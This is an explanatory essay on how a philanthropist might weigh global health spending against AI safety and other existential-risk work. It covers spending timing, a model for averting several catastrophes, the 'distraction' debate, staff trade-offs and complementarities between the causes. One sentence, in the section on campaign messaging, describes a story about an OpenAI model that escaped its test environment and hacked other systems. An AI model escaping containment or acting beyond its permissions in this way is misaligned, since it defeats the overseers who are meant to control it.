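Coefficient Giving is spending more on health now mainly because it expects much more money to arrive later. If other donors are about to fund the best remaining programmes, a dollar spent now can pay for work that won't need funding later. *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the cost of saving one more child could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Berger considers this good news because it would mean charities had already paid for the cheaper measures.

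The donor's $100 million saves 20,000 children at $5,000 each, but only about 6,700 at $15,000. If she invested the money at 7 percent a year, it would take 16 years to triple and make up the difference. She should spend now even if the increase is fairly unlikely, because a 10 percent chance that the cost of saving a child triples within a year is enough to cancel a 7 percent return.

Most of the expected money comes from AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that those pledges were worth about $38 billion when investors valued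 the company at $380 billion. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares. Kaufman, who made the 2015 case for global poverty, and Coefficient Giving both concluded that if the charities a donor cares about will receive far more money next year, her dollars are worth more to them now.

The future health funding might not arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes it as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health. If each turned out half as large as expected, the total would be an eighth of the forecast, and charities that had expanded in anticipation would have to shrink. Coefficient Giving accepts this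 risk because it thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on the companies' own valuations. The timing of that money could still suit AI safety fairly well, since valuations are likely to be highest when AI is advancing fastest. It suits health charities less well, because malaria kills just as many children when AI shares fall. A small part of the AI money will go directly to health charities. Under a policy Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026, any shares it gains from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies go to the Against Malaria Foundation.

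Early money can also prepare a field to use later money well. Charities need time to hire and plan, and existing programmes can't always absorb a sudden increase. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations that year, out of its $1 billion commitment. Part of the new malaria money will go through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. Reid hopes other donors will later give much larger sums through the same partnership.

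The possible arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy, is a separate reason to fund safety research soon. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, and that safety research funded afterwards is useless. If the donor invests $100 million for a year at 7 percent, she will have $107 million but only an 80 percent chance of spending it in time, which is equivalent to having about $86 million.

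A similar argument applies to health. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. If it kills everyone, saved money will help nobody. Either way, a fixed health budget does more good if the donor spends it before transformative AI arrives. The argument is weaker if the new wealth doesn't reach the poorest people, who would still need help. Coefficient Giving treats AI as a secondary reason for the July increase, and Reid leaves it out of the November explanation.

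Shorter AI timelines are therefore a reason to spend both budgets faster, but they also favour AI safety over near-term problems. For a donor who counts only people alive now, the break-even price of cutting existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is about $310 million if the danger is spread over a century and $1 billion if it falls within 20 years.

Spending faster also makes a useless or harmful grant more likely, because each grant gets less checking. To spend faster on AI, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Less checking may still be worthwhile if the danger from AI is close.

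Some opportunities also disappear if nobody funds them in time. As rich governments cut aid, Coefficient Giving granted $3 million on GiveWell's recommendation to support clinics in Somalia that had closed or reduced their services. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent more than 550 deaths for less than $5,500 each. Reopening the clinics after their staff had moved away would probably cost more. Coefficient Giving has also launched a $165 million fund to help governments decide which donor-funded health programmes they can keep.

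A donor has more reason to wait when she expects to learn a lot, when cheaper methods are on the way, or when a field can't yet use her money. None of these applies to a whole cause at once, so she could pay for bed nets this season and hold back money for a type of safety research that has too few people to do it.

### Why a government can't judge catastrophes one at a time

The donor's $100 million is too small to make the world noticeably poorer. But when a government spends several percent of national income on safety, its citizens become poorer, and this changes which projects are worthwhile. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can go wrong by funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

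In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will each cut consumption in half at a known future date. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and later, to avert either one. Averting each costs 35 percent, so both projects pass a cost-benefit test. But people would give up only 60 percent to avert both, because someone who has already given up 35 percent finds the next sacrifice more painful. On a scale of wellbeing where higher is better, averting neither catastrophe scores −5, averting both scores −4.73, and averting just one scores −4.62, so the best policy is to avert one and accept the other.

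To choose among many catastrophes, they convert each project's benefit and cost from shares of consumption into changes in wellbeing:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here w is the largest share of consumption people would give up for ever to avert the catastrophe, and τ is the share they would actually have to give up. The number η measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The government should choose the set of projects with the highest value of:

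(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ product of the (1 + K)s

The benefits of different projects add up, but their costs multiply. Once a government has decided to avert some catastrophes, another project is worth adding only if its B ÷ K is greater than 1 plus the sum of the Bs of the projects already chosen. When η is 1, the ordinary cost-benefit test works.

The government can't reliably find the best set of projects by picking the best single project and then adding others. Suppose averting one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. With η at 2, the first project alone scores 1.33, more than either of the others alone, and all three together score 1.37. The best choice is only the second and third, which together score 1.41.

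The same problem can arise with many small projects. Suppose there are many possible catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. The government should then avert 17 of them when η is 2 and only 6 when η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the rule to seven real dangers. Three of them (floods, storms and earthquakes) are near-term problems that recur often and do limited damage. The table gives their inputs and results, with benefits and costs as shares of consumption.

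| Catastrophe | Expected events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Benefit, η = 2 | Benefit, η = 4 | Worth averting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only if η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only if η = 2 |
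| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only if η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Every benefit in the table exceeds its cost, yet the best policy averts only five of the seven catastrophes when η is 2 and four when η is 4. Greater risk aversion favours protection against a rare but severe climate disaster over protection against frequent but much less damaging storms.

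Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough. For the chance of nuclear terrorism in the next ten years, they averaged one estimate of about 50 percent with others of around 5 percent. Their cost of averting a mega-virus is a best guess. They assumed that bioterrorism would kill few people, so their result for it is of little use in judging the risk from an engineered pathogen that could kill billions. They left out nuclear war and asteroids.

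Equal marginal returns are again the right rule when a government can reduce each risk partially and the cost of each further reduction starts near zero and rises steeply. The government should then reduce every risk somewhat, until the last dollar spent on each one buys the same benefit. The more protection it buys in total, the larger that benefit must still be to justify the spending. If costs don't rise in this way, the best policy for most risks is either to remove them completely or to do nothing about them.

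The effect of risk-reduction spending on the value of other projects depends on how much is spent. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13 percent of American GDP a year, too little to affect their value much. Spending 15.8 percent, the optimal share in Jones's model, certainly would.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second catastrophe other than extinction usually makes averting the first more valuable, because it would leave the survivors poorer and more in need of whatever the first would destroy. A second extinction risk makes averting the first less valuable, because there may be no survivors to benefit. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers this century, each with a 50 percent chance of causing extinction. Its chance of survival is then 25 percent. Removing one danger raises that chance by 25 percentage points, to 50 percent, and removing the other as well raises it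 by another 50. If each project costs as much as 30 points of survival are worth, neither is worth doing alone, but the two together gain 75 points at a cost of 60.

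## Whether the two compete for attention, staff and political support

Any money a donor gives to one cause can't go to the other. Other resources involve a trade-off only if they can move between the two causes. A nurse who gives out malaria medicine in Togo probably couldn't switch to AI safety research, so the two causes don't compete for her. A voter can worry about both malaria and AI, perhaps without worrying less about either. But a parliament that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another.

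### The distraction claim

Most of the dispute about attention concerns AI. Critics say warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination and deepfake pornography. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argued this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender repeated the charge in 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*.

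Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* described two ways that talk of all-powerful machines could draw attention and political support away from near-term problems. It said such talk makes countries race to build the machines, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said the talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

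The easiest part of the claim to test is whether the public becomes less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, which warned of catastrophe from AI, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits.

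Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
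| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as 0.42 seems unlikely. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

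These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but they can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant can rate every risk as high, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to leave something out. The experiments also compared two kinds of harm from AI, so they don't show whether talk of extinction draws concern away from malaria or poverty.

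*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but later studies of campaign messages are relevant. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that campaigners seeking public support have a reason to talk about present harms even if they worry most about extinction.

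A consultancy's focus groups support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that both conservatives and liberals liked a story that began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes.

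Support for a cause in a poll doesn't show what people would give up for it. In 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A respondent could agree with that and still oppose taking any money or time from work on pandemics or nuclear war.

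### Political effort

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a critic who changed his mind about the politics, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument", which he had come to think failed for both advocacy groups and individual opinion. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early case in which campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe had helped each other, even though they were unwilling to work together.

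One order that covered both subjects is weak evidence about legislative time in general, because an executive order can have many chapters, while a crowded parliamentary calendar may have room for only one AI bill. According to the article that quotes Narayanan, attention to present harms can also make it harder to interest officials in existential risk. Its example is American officials who came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics. The article doesn't measure this effect, and a commenter noted that Hoes and Gilardi hadn't tested whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

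*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that warnings about extinction from AI distract from its present harms, and questions whether each step follows. For example, investment in AI and warnings about extinction both rose after the release of ChatGPT, which could have caused both. Even if the warnings increased investment, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives can distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

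How people define AI safety could also shift political effort between the two causes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the term means only preventing future catastrophes, researchers who study present harms will have to justify their work by its effect on those catastrophes. Governments seeking advice on AI safety may then leave out experts on present harms. This is a plausible way for one cause to crowd out the other, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

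There seems to be no study of whether legislators who take up extinction risk spend less time on health aid. Researchers could look for a trade-off by counting the hearings, bills and civil servants devoted to each subject before and after the AI warnings of 2023. They would have to account for other changes in those years, such as elections and the release of more capable AI systems.

### Staff

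Some people, such as economists, grantmakers and public health officials, have the skills to work on either cause, and Kaufman's 2022 career advice assumed that people could choose between them. But nobody seems to have counted how many have switched from one to the other, or tracked what happened to the work they left.

When someone leaves global health to work on existential risk, the loss to global health depends on who replaces them. Suppose a grantmaker oversees $10 million a year in malaria grants, which save 2,000 lives at $5,000 each. If she leaves for AI safety and her replacement's grants save 1,950, the loss is 50 lives a year. If nobody replaces her and the money goes unspent, the loss is 2,000.

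At the donor's estimate of $333 million per basis point, AI safety research saves a present life for about $406, before correcting for age and timing. The grantmaker would then make up for the 50 lives if her work added as much value as $20,000 of AI grants. To make up for 2,000 lives, it would have to add as much value as $810,000 of grants. With the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk, both amounts would be about eight times larger.

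Coefficient Giving is now trying to bring some global health experts into work on AI. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) invited proposals on how health and poverty work should prepare for transformative AI. It welcomed people who knew poorer countries well and people who had never worked on the future of AI. Most of them would still work on health and poverty rather than move into extinction prevention.

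### Joint projects and how to credit them

The call describes several ways AI could change health and development work. If AI compressed decades of medical research into a few years, the main obstacle might become approving the new treatments and getting them to poor people. If AI did the remote work that poor countries now sell abroad, those countries could lose a common route to growth.

Mousa's examples of possible grants include a quarterly tracker of AI's effect on outsourcing jobs and a new organisation to work on access to drugs that AI discovers. Grants could range from less than $100,000 to $10 million. Coefficient Giving judges these projects by their expected effect on health and prosperity, and sends work on extinction-level threats to a separate fund. These are therefore near-term projects chosen with transformative AI in mind, and any reduction in existential risk would be a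 side benefit.

Work on AI's present harms might also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms could make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI-generated falsehoods might weaken the response to a deadly pandemic. The paper calls for estimates of how likely such effects are but doesn't provide them, so a donor can't yet reliably quantify this benefit.

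The case that pandemic preparedness serves both causes is clearer. If Shulman and Thornley are right that protection against outbreaks like Covid-19 is enough to justify the cost of the biosecurity measures they propose, the reduction in extinction risk costs nothing extra.

To count both of a project's benefits, the donor should divide the possible disasters into groups that don't overlap, estimate the benefit in each group, and add up the results, counting the cost only once. Suppose a $100 million disease surveillance network would save 12,000 lives in ordinary outbreaks and also reduce extinction risk by 0.02 basis points, which would save 16,400 people alive today in expectation.

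| $100 million grant | Ordinary outbreaks | Extinction | Total lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance network | 12,000 | 16,400 | 28,400 |
| Health charities at $4,500 per life | – | – | 22,000 |

The network does better than the health charities when both benefits are counted, though it does worse on either one alone. Saving 12,000 lives through health charities would cost $54 million, so the donor can treat the other $46 million of the network's cost as the price of the risk reduction. That comes to $2.3 billion per basis point, below her uncorrected break-even price of $3.7 billion. A funder with separate budgets could divide the cost the same way, taking $54 million from health and $46 million from risk reduction.

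If she started with an estimate of the deaths prevented in all pandemics, which already includes extinction, and then added the 16,400 extinction deaths again, she would count 44,800 lives saved instead of 28,400. If the network cost $150 million, this mistake would lead her to fund it, even though health charities could save about 33,000 lives with the same money. If she also counts future generations, she should add their value only to the extinction column, unless she has separate reasons to think that ordinary outbreaks change the far future.

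Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, so the benefit of protection against Covid-scale pandemics can be added to it. They put that benefit at $32 billion a year, or about $225 billion over a decade when discounted at 7 percent. Adding this to the $646 billion in their conservative case raises the benefit of the $400 billion package from $1.60 to about $2.20 per dollar. The total still leaves out pandemics between these two sizes, such as one that kills 500 million people.

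### Why saving a child is worth more if humanity survives

Preventing extinction also makes health work more valuable. Suppose a child saved from malaria would live another 60 years if humanity survived, but there is a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Her expected number of further years is the sum of her chances of living to the end of each one:

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45

At $4,500 per child, each expected year of life costs $100 instead of $75. Halving the yearly risk would add about seven years to the child's expected life without any change to the malaria programme.

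The idea comes from research on competing risks, dangers that can each kill the same person. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argued that a programme against one disease can also reduce deaths from others. An earlier version, *Applying the competing-risks model to multi-cause mortality*, starts from the fact that "an individual cannot die twice". A family gains little by protecting a child from measles if tetanus is likely to kill her first. Once she has a tetanus vaccine, protection against measles is worth more, so the family has a stronger reason to pay for it.

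The total fall in deaths can therefore be larger than the vaccine's direct effect. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1999) discusses evidence for this from the World Health Organization's programme to vaccinate against tetanus in newborns.

Families probably don't think about human extinction when deciding whether to vaccinate a child, so the change in behaviour may not carry over. Extinction risk still reduces the number of years the child can expect to live, but usually by less than in the example, where a yearly risk of 1 percent implies a 45 percent chance of extinction within 60 years. If the risk is one in six over a century, as Ord estimates, and is spread evenly, the child can expect about 57 years instead of 60.

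The extra value from funding both causes is also tiny for a single donor. If the donor saves 22,000 children, a one-basis-point reduction in extinction risk protects 22,000 more people. This adds about two expected lives to the 820,000 present lives that the reduction would already save in expectation.

Two causes can make each other more valuable and still compete for the same money. In a paper prompted by Dow and colleagues' work, the economist Fwu-Ranq Chang found that investments against different health risks can become substitutes if certain conditions fail, so that a person who spends more on one spends less on another. A donor also has a fixed budget, and a high risk of extinction gives her a reason to move money away from health, because it lowers the life expectancy of each child she saves.

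Extinction risk also affects which health work should take priority. If the risk is 1 percent a year, treating someone's pain this year loses about 1 percent of its expected value. A programme that raises a child's earnings 30 years from now loses about 26 percent, because there is only a 74 percent chance that humanity will survive that long.
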